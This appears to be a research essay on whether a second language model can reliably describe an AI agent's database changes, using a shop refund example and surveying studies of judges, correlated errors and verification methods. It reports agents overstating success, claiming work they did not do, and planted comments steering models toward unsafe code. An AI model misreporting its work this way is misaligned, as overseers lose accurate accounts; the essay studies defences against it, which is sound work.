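A shop could use the same language model twice, once to refund order 1042 and once to describe the rows that changed. Even if it uses two different models, their developers probably trained them in similar ways. A sceptic could therefore argue that the second account is hardly worth having:

1. Agents' self-reports contain errors because agents claim more than their evidence supports, keep mistaken beliefs from the work, learned in training that apparent success earns a reward, or lack information.
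2. A describing model is also a language model.
3. So the same causes produce errors in its descriptions.
4. Accounts whose errors have the same causes are usually wrong about the same things.
5. So the description adds little to the agent's report, and the shop loses the benefit of having records that the agent didn't write.

A describing model may not repeat all the errors of an agent's self-report, even though both are language models. Some of the causes lie in how language models work and how companies train them. Others come from the agent's position during the task, since it ran the commands, made guesses along the way and learned only what its tools returned. A human employee in that position would make some of the same errors. A language model that didn't do the task might avoid them, so the causes should be considered separately. Most of the relevant experiments tested language models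 as judges of agents' work, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write descriptions.

### Claims beyond the evidence

This cause carries over most easily to a describing model because it doesn't depend on who did the work. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' study had a record of which files they had opened, yet many still claimed to have read every file. Giving a model the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that it will claim only what the evidence supports.

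One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows how a describing model could repeat an agent's claim. A user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back. The routine had discarded every chunk of SQL because each one began with a comment.

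A describing model that received only the file difference would find new calls to a table-creation routine and might well write the same sentence as the agent. A net difference of the database, taken after the restart, would have shown no new tables. So whether the error recurs depends partly on which records the model receives.

The shop can ask a describing model only what changed, which probably reduces overstatement, since most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified were about whether the task had succeeded. But the model still has to choose a verb, and the status in row 3 makes it easy to write "refunded" where the records support only "requested a refund".

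### Beliefs carried over from the work

An agent that misunderstands something early in a task may misreport it at the end. A describing model that starts a new conversation with only the change records doesn't inherit that misunderstanding, even if it is the same model, because the misunderstanding came from the agent's conversation.

A describing model could still make the agent's mistake independently. Suppose the shop's agent set the customer's store credit to 0 because it took "store credit" to mean money that the shop owed on this order. A describing model that reads the same column name could make the same guess and report that the shop had settled what it owed. Starting afresh removes mistaken beliefs that came from events during the task, but a misleading name can still produce the same error.

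The advantage shrinks further if somebody gives the describing model the agent's account. The account makes the rows much easier to interpret, but a false one can have a large effect on a model that relies on it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* reports an experiment that stopped agents just after they wrote to a database, in 65 groups of everyday tasks such as sending emails. The experiment independently varied whether the write was really in the database and whether the recorded tool response reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task.

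| Write in the database? | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
|---|---|---|
| No | 28% | 45% |
| Yes | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of its runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In the shop, a duplicate row could mean a second refund.

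These models were continuing a task rather than describing one, and the false statement came from a tool's response rather than an agent's report. The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may have made it unusually persuasive. But the models could have queried the database, and evidently they often didn't. A describing model given a false account along with the rows might rely on that account in the same way.

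Some evidence suggests that a model corrects another's errors more readily than its own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong claim and changed only its label. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the label attributed it to an outside source, such as a user, than when the label attributed it to the model's own thoughts. The difference was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. So a describing model may well catch a false claim that the agent would have let stand.

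However, the subjects included mathematics and logical deduction, where a model can find the error by working through the problem again. Nobody can tell from the sentence "I refunded order 1042" that the customer also lost 20 euros. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway the language models that judge it.

Even without the agent's report, a describing model may still read text the agent wrote, because change records contain file names, code comments and free-text fields whose content the agent may have chosen. Suppose the agent wrote "removed expired voucher credit" in the notes column of the new audit log entry in row 5. The entry is reliable evidence that the agent entered those words, but not that they are true. A describing model could easily combine rows 5 and 7 into "removed 20 euros of expired voucher credit", and the employee would no longer have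 a reason to ask about the 20 euros.

People make this mistake too. Yang and colleagues cite a study of programmers in which one participant relied on a code comment that described behaviour the code didn't have. But deleting all such text from the records would remove too much, because some of it is part of the effect. The customer will read the email queued in row 6, so a good description may need to mention the promise it contains. It can do so safely by presenting the words as the content of a message or note, as in "added a note that the credit had expired".

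### A precedent from virtual machine monitoring

Computer security researchers had already encountered this problem in monitoring virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, called the guest, and it is run by software called a hypervisor. Researchers monitor the guest from the hypervisor because malicious software that takes over the guest can switch off any security program inside it. But the hypervisor has access only to the contents of memory and the processor's registers, while the person monitoring the machine wants to know about files and running programs. Chen and Noble named this gap in 2001.

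Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, surveyed the tools researchers had built to bridge the semantic gap. They found that the tools had largely succeeded by trusting the guest again, although researchers had often built them because they distrusted the guest.

Listing the running programs shows how this happens. Linux keeps a list in memory with a record for each program. A monitoring tool can use the Linux source code to work out the layout of these records, then find the start of the list and follow it from one record to the next. But Linux uses a separate tree of programs to decide what runs when. Malicious software can remove its record from the list and leave it in the tree, so that it continues to run but the tool doesn't find it. The tool misses the program, despite reading the memory correctly, because it relies on the guest to keep the list complete.

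Other methods in the survey have similar weaknesses. Some tools learn the layout of memory from a clean copy of the guest, on the assumption that the real one will behave the same way. Others put a small reporting program inside the guest, and that program depends on the guest's kernel for accurate information. Jain and colleagues therefore distinguish a "weak" semantic gap, the engineering problem of interpreting memory, from a "strong" one, the problem of interpreting it without trusting the guest. In 2014 they considered the weak gap largely solved and the strong one open.

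The comparison with describing models holds when the model relies on the agent's words. If it uses the agent's report to interpret the seven rows, it has bridged only the weak gap. Although the rows come from an independent source, their interpretation depends on the agent's report, and the result may look as convincing as one that doesn't depend on the agent.

A compromised guest controls both the memory and the structures that a tool needs to interpret it. The shop's agent normally doesn't control the equivalent structures, because the shop's developers defined the tables and wrote the refund function. A describing model can therefore rely on these without trusting the agent. This advantage disappears if the agent can also change the software, as a coding agent often can. For example, the agent could add a column called "expired_credit" and move the customer's 20 euros into it, and the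 describing model would then be interpreting the change through a name the agent chose.

The survey also deals mostly with attackers who hide deliberately, whereas many errors in agents' reports are probably not attempts to hide anything. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the lost store credit won't try to disguise row 7.

In another way, the precedent makes describing models look better than they are. A tool that lists programs from outside is ordinary code and doesn't tend to make the guest's mistakes. But a describing model might make the agent's mistakes even if it reads nothing the agent wrote, because similar training may have given them similar tendencies.

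Jain and colleagues also discuss InkTag, a system that makes use of an untrusted account. When the guest changes an application's memory, it sends the hypervisor a message identifying the application request that the change is meant to fulfil. The hypervisor then checks whether the change fits that request. The message helps the hypervisor find the relevant facts but isn't treated as evidence. A describing model could likewise use an agent's report as a list of claims to check.

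### Optimism about one's own work

Training that rewards apparent success could teach a model to exaggerate its own achievements or to write reassuringly about any work. If it teaches only the first habit, the problem should mostly disappear when a model describes another agent's work.

Several experiments compared how models judge their own work with how they judge other work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code and other actions, either in the conversation where the model had produced them or in a new one where a user presented them. On code whose correctness the researchers could check, ratings in a new conversation separated good code from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Longer reasoning didn't consistently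 help.

The drop occurred mainly because models rated incorrect code more generously. In one setting, with planted comments in the code files encouraging unsafe changes, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it rated its own work in the original conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect. For the shop, this suggests that starting a new conversation matters more than hiding who did the work.

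*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect from labels. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices. Because no model wrote any text, none could favour its own style. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the models did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. But selections labelled "your own selection" scored on average about 0.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those labelled "another language model", and it made no difference whether the label was true.

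The two results may differ because story elements have no correct score, which leaves more room for a label to influence the judge. Describing database rows is closer to judging code, since the rows largely determine whether a description is right. A shop can avoid the problem by not mentioning who made the changes.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that most of the strong self-preference reported in earlier experiments could be explained by judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. They took cases in which a judge had answered a question badly and then preferred its own answer to a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a different model and asked the judge to choose again. The judge often still chose the bad answer. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.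 Some self-preference remained, and many of the judges were older models, such as versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will accept a bad one no matter who wrote it. If a describing model wrongly accepts that the bank has paid the customer, the employee is still misinformed, even if the model would have accepted the same claim from any agent.

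A new conversation doesn't guarantee much better checking either. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. In a new conversation, the model found only about 27% of the errors. Its F1 score was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%. The study is small, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

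Models asked to find faults can also make the opposite error and reject correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. Only that reviewer significantly improved accuracy. A describing model told to be suspicious might likewise flag row 7 correctly but also flag the queued email and the audit entry.

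The "self-praise" in Qwen-AgentWorld is the strongest evidence that a describing model may repeat the errors of self-report. That model was predicting what tools would return, not reporting on its own work, so training can produce reassuring language outside self-reports. A summary for the employee of how the refund went leaves much more room for such language than a plain list of changed values.

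### Missing context

In the refund example, the describing model has more information than the agent about what changed, because it has all seven rows, but it may have less about why. For example, the customer may have emailed the shop to say that the 20 euros came from a voucher and to ask the shop to cancel it. The agent would have read that email, but the describing model would have only a record of the balance falling to 0.

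An experiment with a simulated refund desk shows how much a model's judgments depend on what it receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correctly handled refund requests and introduced one fault into each, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer did not change. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the runs.

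When the model received only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these four faults. It flagged the matching runs without faults just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model received every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

This is strong evidence against the claim that two accounts must share their errors because both come from language models. Both accounts here came from the same model, and its errors changed completely with its input and instructions. But the model also had the desk's written procedure, which set out when a refund was allowed. A describing model with seven rows and no such procedure would be in a much worse position. The step-by-step instructions also had a drawback. The model usually missed the fault when it was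 an invented promise in the reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts.

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took agents' runs that seven models had judged correctly and hid part of each run to measure how the loss of detail affected the verdicts. When they replaced several small operations with one named action, 31.0% of the correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. The figure was 30.9% when they hid the steps of a second agent that the first had delegated work to, and 20.3% when they removed earlier parts of the history. Restoring the missing details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

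The named action resembles the shop's refund function, which changes seven rows and returns only "success". Change records show the details that this output leaves out, so in this respect the describing model has an advantage over the agent. The experiment provides less evidence about details that change records lack, such as the customer's email or the rule about vouchers. The failure rates also include cases where a model gave no usable verdict. Giving no verdict is a failure for a judge, but a description can reasonably say "the records don't show why the credit was removed".

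A model may instead fill the gap with an assumption. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge without the decisive evidence must rely on its prior assumptions, and may reject a valid approach because it is unfamiliar. A describing model might assume that refunds always cancel vouchers, or that they never do, and the employee would learn nothing about this shop from either assumption. Access to more evidence helps. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could inspect the agent's environment scored 0.13 higher on F1, on average, than judges that received only a written record.

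In the shop, most of the missing context is available without asking the agent. The employee has the original request, the mail server has the customer's email, and the developers have the code of the refund function. Supplying this context therefore wouldn't make the description depend on the agent again, though the sceptic could reply that the agent is its natural source. Only the agent can supply its own reasons, but the describing model doesn't need those to state what changed.

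### When both accounts miss the same problem

Even if some causes carry over, a second account is still useful if it is wrong about different things. Suppose the employee reads both the agent's report and the description, and notices a problem if either one mentions it. The problem goes unnoticed only if both accounts miss it. If each misses a share p of all problems and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

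P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The p² term is the share of problems that both would miss if their errors were independent. The other term, the covariance, is the additional share that both miss because their errors are correlated. With p = 0.2 and independent errors, both miss 4% of the problems (0.2² = 0.04). With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12).

At that correlation, the describing model misses 60% of the problems that the agent missed (12% out of 20%). If their errors were independent, it would miss only 20% of them. The employee is still better off than with the agent's report alone, because the share of unnoticed problems falls from 20% to 12%. The benefit disappears only at a correlation of 1.

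The correlation matters more, in relative terms, as models improve. If each account misses 5% of problems, both miss 0.25% of them when their errors are independent, but about 2.6%, more than ten times as many, when the correlation is 0.5.

Measured correlations between language models' errors vary widely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) to convert this into an effective number of independent judges, which is about 2.2. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

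Kohli used the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer, and some sentences were ambiguous, so some shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The table applies the formula to these results, assuming for illustration that each account misses 20% of problems.

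| Models compared | Average error correlation | Share of problems both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models (hypothetical) | 0 | 4.0% |
| A frontier and an open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Three frontier models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13.0% |

The correlation in the second row is low, but the open-weight models were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters, and chose wrongly about a third of the time. Combining a frontier model with one of them would therefore increase independence but reduce accuracy.

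Two accounts can also contain the same error, which is worse for the employee than two different errors. If the agent reports a refund of 39.90 euros and the description gives 93.90, the employee has a reason to check the rows. If both give the same wrong amount, each seems to confirm the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

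*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same tendency in questions about law. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If someone asked several models whether deleting clause 7 had removed the customer's right to withhold payment, the models' agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they were right.

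All of these experiments gave the models the same questions and the same information. An agent and a describing model usually have different information, which can make their errors much less correlated. If the agent leaves out the lost store credit because the refund function returned only "success", the describing model has row 7 and wouldn't leave it out for that reason. If both have to guess what a confusing column name means, the correlation may be as high as in the table, or higher. The correlation between an agent's errors and a describing model's therefore depends on the kind of error.

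### When the argument succeeds

The sceptic's argument therefore holds for only some sentences in a description. It holds when the agent's words are the model's only basis for a sentence. If the note in row 5 is the only evidence that the 20 euros came from an expired voucher, then the describing model is restating the agent's claim when it writes "removed expired voucher credit". The argument also holds if the agent controls the names and structures that the model uses to interpret the records.

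It also succeeds when neither account is based on evidence about a point and both models are likely to make the same assumption. For example, the records stop at a pending refund, but the word "refunded" could lead both models to assume that the customer has received the money. A second model from another company might well assume the same.

The argument fails when the records establish a fact that the agent didn't know or left out, and the describing model can read them without the agent's help. For example, the records show that the customer's store credit fell from 20.00 to 0.00. The describing model may still omit this, but not because the refund function returned only "success".

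## Ways to check a model's description against the records

Suppose a describing model receives the seven changed rows for order 1042 and writes:

> The customer received a refund of 39.90 euros for order 1042. The agent marked the order as refunded, raised the recorded stock by 1, added an audit log entry and queued an email to the customer.

Most of this is right. But the refund in row 1 is still pending, so the records don't show that the customer received anything. The description also leaves out the 20 euros of store credit that the customer lost. Few checks catch both errors:

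| Check | "The customer received a refund" | Missing store credit |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim cites records | Caught only if something also checks what the records mean | Missed |
| Every change needs a claim | Missed | Caught |
| A program replays the description | Caught only if the replay gives row 1 the wrong status | Usually caught |
| Testers plant known changes | Shows how often the model makes this error | Shows how often the model makes this error |
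| People review reusable rules | Prevented if the reviewer corrects the wording | Listed as a leftover change |
| Templates state what rules establish | Prevented, except in the model's own sentences | Caught only if the program lists leftover changes |
| The model may leave a question open | Avoided if the model recognises the gap | Missed |

All of these work better if the model hasn't received the agent's own report, which could contain the same errors.

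### Pointers from claims to records

One check is to require the model to cite the records behind each statement. For "The customer received a refund of 39.90 euros", the model might cite rows 1 to 3, and a program can confirm that those rows exist and contain the number 39.90. This catches invented changes because the model would have no row to cite if it wrote, for example, that the agent cancelled a delivery.

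Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, require a pointer for every positive statement about what an agent did. Their system starts from the execution trace, which records the agent's actions and what its tools returned:

1. A model splits the user's question into separate requirements, such as each fact the answer needs.
2. For each step of the trace, a model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and which ones the evidence supported, with pointers to the trace.
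3. An ordinary program discards pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check asks whether the cited text really implies the statement.
4. A model turns what is left into prose, under instructions to add nothing.

Annotators wrote reference reports by hand for 32 traces. The system's reports matched an average of 82% of the reference entries, compared with 6% for reports the same model wrote from a single prompt. The gap is large partly because one wrong detail failed an entry, and because the single prompt had to produce the whole report at once. The comparison tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the pointers contributed. The agents were also answering questions rather than changing databases, so the results may not apply to descriptions of database changes.

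A valid pointer shows that a record exists, but the record may not mean what the model claims. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about logs in general in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. A log can show that a program used or produced something, but deciding whether one item supports another always takes judgment. They consider an agent's citation for its own claim the weakest evidence of support.

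The check therefore has to cover meaning too. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, in which a model grades an agent's work against a list of criteria and cites the exact location of its evidence for each claim. A program compares simple values, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the grader's earlier reasoning can't influence it.

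On 860 criteria, dropping all of these checks lowered SAURON's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93 and cut its cost by 40%. Dropping only the separate model call lowered the score just as much, so the benefit came from checking interpretations. The checks are probably worth their cost when an agent handles refunds, but may not be when it sorts email.

A checker that reads only the cited passage can still go wrong. If the describing model cites row 3 alone, the checker sees the status "refunded" but not the word "pending" in row 1, and may well accept that the customer has the money. It would be safer to give the checker every recorded change linked to the order, not just the rows the model cited.

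### Accounting for every change

Pointers can't reveal the missing store credit, because the description contains no claim about it. To find omissions, a program has to start from the changes instead. Let D again be the set of recorded changes, and S(c) the changes that claim c cites. For claims c₁ to cₙ, the unexplained changes are

U = D \ (S(c₁) ∪ ... ∪ S(cₙ))

For the flawed description, U contains only row 7. The program can add "The customer's store credit fell from 20.00 to 0.00" to the description without any information about why the credit fell. Papavassiliou and colleagues required their rules for RDF to be complete in the same way. For model-written descriptions, this check is only a proposal, with no measurements of how many omissions it would catch.

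This check doesn't catch a claim that gives a change the wrong name. It counts row 1 as explained whether the claim citing it is "requested a refund" or "the customer received a refund".

A model can also satisfy the program without telling the reader anything more. If its instructions say that every row needs a claim, it may add row 7 to the list of rows behind "the customer received a refund". Then U is empty, but the employee still doesn't know about the 20 euros. To prevent this, the program could count a change as explained only if the claim states the new value or a reviewed rule connects the change to the claim. As with assertions about an expected result, a claim should cover only the columns it names.

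For a bulk change, such as the 1,000 new prices, U would contain only the exceptions to the stated formula. Accounting for the changes in D cannot reveal a change that is missing from D. For example, if Stripe sent the customer its own email, the shop's database has no row for it.

### Replaying a description

A good description should contain enough information to reproduce the change. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) tests language models this way. A model receives the old and new versions of some code and describes the edit. A second pass receives only the old code and the description, and tries to produce the new code. If B is the state before the task, A the state afterwards, and T(d) the operation that a translator derives from description d, the test is whether

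T(d)(B) = A

The second pass might reproduce an edit from the old code alone, so the researchers also run it with the uninformative description "Edit." and measure how much the real description improves the result. A shop could use the employee's original request, such as "Refund order 1042", as its baseline. If the model's description reproduces the rows no better than that request does, it has added nothing to the request.

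Using this check on an agent's database changes is only a proposal, but the refund example shows how it would work. The translator turns the flawed description into changes to a copy of the old database. Because the description omits the store credit, the replayed balance is 20.00 instead of the recorded 0.00, and the program reports the difference.

The result for "the customer received a refund" depends on which status the translator writes in the new refunds row. If it writes "succeeded", the mismatch with the recorded "pending" shows that the description is wrong. If it writes "pending" because the shop's refunds always start that way, the replay matches the record and the false claim passes the check.

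The translator must also apply only what the description states. Suppose it runs the shop's own refund function, and that function contains the bug that removes store credit. The replayed database will then match the real one exactly, including row 7, although the description never mentioned the credit. (A replay also has to stay away from Stripe, or the customer may get a second refund.)

Some values won't match even if the description is perfect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that clock readings, random choices and calls to outside services may not give the same result twice, so a replay needs their recorded results. The shop would have to supply the audit log's time and the refund's identifier, or leave them out of the comparison.

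An error by the translator may also cause a mismatch. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) deliberately uses such errors by having a model describe a program in general terms and then rebuild it, because the imperfect result is often a slightly altered program that is useful for testing. A team that replays descriptions would get similar but unwanted alterations and would have to investigate each one.

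A false description can also pass the check, which is worse than a true one failing because it raises no alarm. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), which proposes a similar round trip for software projects, warns that making the same error in both directions can preserve a false claim. For example, if the describing model misreads a column name and reports the lost store credit as a settled debt, and the translator misreads the name in the same way, the replay will match the records even though the description is false.

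### Planting known changes

A shop can estimate how often a describing model misses a change by planting changes and counting how many appear in the descriptions. Kaya and colleagues tested their scoring program this way, by damaging databases on purpose. The shop can use the estimate to decide whether to use the model at all, though the employee still can't tell from it whether today's description is wrong.

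The closest test so far used code. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SilentSwap, a benchmark of 100 software projects with five planted changes each. Every change makes the software behave differently from its documentation, but the project's existing tests still pass. A model receives the documentation and the altered code, and must find and explain the changes.

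GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.428 out of 1 for identifying the responsible code and 0.598 for explaining what had changed. When a program arranged the evidence into linked behaviours, each with its condition, operation and result, the score for identifying the code rose to 0.570, but the score for explaining the change stayed at 0.598. Better organised evidence may also help a model identify row 7 without helping it explain why the credit disappeared.

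SilentSwap is harder than describing change records in one way, because the model receives neither the old code nor a list of differences. Two other language models gave the scores for finding and explaining, so those scores may contain errors. A separate measure, which compares line numbers and needs no judge, suggests that input size affects performance. Averaged over three models, it fell from 0.557 for the smallest third of the inputs to 0.429 for the largest third.

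A test also needs unaltered cases to count false alarms. Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs, each with one faulty version of an agent's work and one clean version from the same episode. SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. Autorubric, a simpler judge, flagged 84% of the faulty versions and 13% of the clean ones when it received the full trace.

The averages don't show how poorly Autorubric did when the agent's claims contradicted the final state. In these cases, it flagged the clean versions far more often than the faulty ones, even with the full trace. It had no access to the state itself. SAURON could compare the claims with the state, and its detection rate on these cases was 90 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. But the same team built SAURON and the test, and all the episodes came from one agent doing a personal assistant's work, so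 SAURON might do worse on other planted faults.

A shop could copy the records of 100 ordinary refunds, alter each copy so that the customer also loses some store credit, and check whether the model's descriptions mention the loss. It could also make copies that differ only in whether the refund is pending, succeeded or failed, and check that the wording changes to match. A perfect score on 100 cases wouldn't prove that the model always mentions the lost credit, because a model that omits 3% of such changes would still get that score about 5% of the time. The planted changes also need to resemble real mistakes, because a model that reports a missing 20 euros may omit a missing 20 cents.

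### Rules that a model writes and people review

A model can write a lifting rule for refunds once. After a developer corrects the rule, an ordinary program can use it to describe every later refund, so the developer reviews one rule instead of hundreds of descriptions a week.

Security researchers already use models this way to read system logs, as Ghosh and colleagues did with Auto-Prov. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) describes Matryoshka, which uses language models only to write the programs that read the logs.

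This protects against manipulation, because a program that contains no language model can't follow instructions written in a log. The log's text could still influence the model that wrote the program. In the refund example, an agent's note about "expired voucher credit" in the audit log might mislead a model that describes the changes, but the AUDIT rule doesn't read the note.

The model needs context to write a good rule. In *IoT Miner* (Brzychczy, Jessen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 named groups of engine readings from a mining vehicle. Its names became more accurate and consistent when the prompt explained how the vehicle loads, carries and dumps rock, and what the readings mean. A shop should similarly give the model its refund code, its voucher terms and examples of changed rows.

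The rule writer also has to account for what the evidence can't show. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write programs that check agents' work, and its prompt begins by listing the evidence that will be available. The model must base every test on that evidence and compare states wherever doing so can settle the question. If the evidence can't show whether a requirement was met, the model must skip that requirement instead of inventing a test. A rule writer following this instruction would not use the shop's tables to write a rule for "the customer received the money."

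Reviewers have to catch the model's mistakes, such as a draft rule that treats a frequent bug as a normal part of a refund. Any mistake they miss will appear in every later description. No one has measured how these business rules compare with fresh descriptions, so the savings and error rates are still unknown.

### Fixed wording for established facts

Even when a rule describes a change correctly, a model can introduce an error by rewording the description. It can easily turn "requested a full refund" into "refunded the customer". A template prevents this by having a program insert the amount and order number into a pre-approved sentence when the REFUND rule matches. The model then writes only about changes that no rule covers.

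*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to electricity networks. The language model chooses the tools and explains the results, but a number reaches the operator only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed a check. If the check fails and retries don't help, the system reports the failure to the operator instead of inventing a number. When scheduling electric car charging, a model on its own left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much demand unmet as one that called a solver. This is good evidence for letting solvers do the calculations, but little evidence on whether fixed wording makes a description more accurate.

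Vineis and colleagues come closer to testing this. They gave the same restricted narrator either their validated reports or reports that a model had written freely. Human judges considered 94% of the narratives from validated reports sufficiently complete, compared with 48% of those from freely written reports. Yet 90% of the narratives from the freely written reports were faithful to those reports, so the narrator mostly carried over the reports' errors and omissions.

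A template has the same limitation, because it repeats its author's mistakes, such as RESTOCK's "Returned 1 item to stock", in the same words every time. The model's own sentences also need checking, because it could still write "The customer now has the money" directly below an accurate template.

### Leaving a question open

The seven rows don't establish whether the customer has received the money, and the model's description should say so. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this principle in its rules for evidence. Its system decides in advance whether a record of the agent's actions is enough to verify a claim or the result itself must be inspected. A claim that needs inspection stays unverified if only the record is available, however convincing the record is. By this standard, "the customer received a refund" would need evidence from the customer's bank.

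The system also ties each claim about an action to a digest, a short code computed from the recorded tool call and its result, so a claim can't refer to a call that never happened. In a test on 36 programming tasks, the system chose the best of five attempts at each task, some of which had succeeded and some of which had failed. It was right on 30 tasks, while a judge that used the same model to score each attempt was right on 24. However, a tie for first place counted as right if any of the tied attempts had succeeded, which favours a system with only a few possible verdicts. Models still interpret the task and review the evidence, so a certificate can be wrong.

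*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly what a checker gains by declining to answer. It checks agents that operate phones and computers, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The agent's message that it has finished can't by itself count as proof. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, VeriCUA gave a verdict in 82% of cases and was right in 95.1% of those. A judge that always answered was right in 78.4% of all cases. The table converts these figures, and those for the desktop tasks in OSWorld, into results per 100 cases:

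| Checker | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, AndroidWorld | 78 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge that always answers, AndroidWorld | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 69 | 9 | 22 |
| Judge that always answers, OSWorld | 73 | 27 | 0 |

On the phone tasks, VeriCUA gave as many right answers as the judge and less than a fifth as many wrong ones, but it left 18 cases for a person. VeriCUA also inspected the phone itself, so its advantage doesn't come only from declining to answer. For a refund, the extra work for a person seems worthwhile. But because a model can avoid errors by leaving questions open, any accuracy figure for such a model should be reported with the share of questions it answered.

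An open question is more useful if the description says what would settle it. Yang and colleagues propose that coding agents list pending checks separately from established results. For the refund, the description could read, "Requested a refund of 39.90 euros. Not yet confirmed: whether Stripe has completed it." This wouldn't help with the store credit, because a model that missed row 7 wouldn't list it as something to check.

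### What current systems and benchmarks lack

Existing benchmarks cover only parts of these checks. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that follows an agent's work from its evidence and tool outputs to its claims, the resulting changes in other systems, and recovery from mistakes. Some test whether a source supports a claim, and others test whether an agent uses tools safely. None scores whether a trace helps anyone repair the damage. The survey may have missed some benchmarks because it started from 15 chosen works and followed their citations. No independent coder checked the ratings.

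Completeness is especially hard to measure because the missing actions are unrecorded. The survey found no agreed way to calculate what share of an agent's actions a trace contains. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test environment that records everything, then comparing an ordinary trace with the full record. The shop needs something like this before it relies on the check that accounts for every change, because that check treats D as complete.

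Correct links between claims and records are also hard to define. Two careful people might disagree about whether the audit entry in row 5 supports "refunded the order" or needs a claim of its own. Scoring a model against one person's answer would then partly measure how much people disagree. The survey suggests scoring each link separately and giving less weight to those that annotators dispute.

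More detailed logging won't solve this, because no log entry records whether a row supports a sentence in the model's description. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging ordinary steps and spending the remaining money on replay and human labelling.

They also found that the published descriptions of tracing systems don't report protection against later editing. A customer disputing the loss of 20 euros has more reason to mind this than a shop debugging its own agent, because the shop keeps the records and could change row 7. A cryptographic signature could show that nobody had altered the row since the shop signed it, but not whether the shop was entitled to take the credit.
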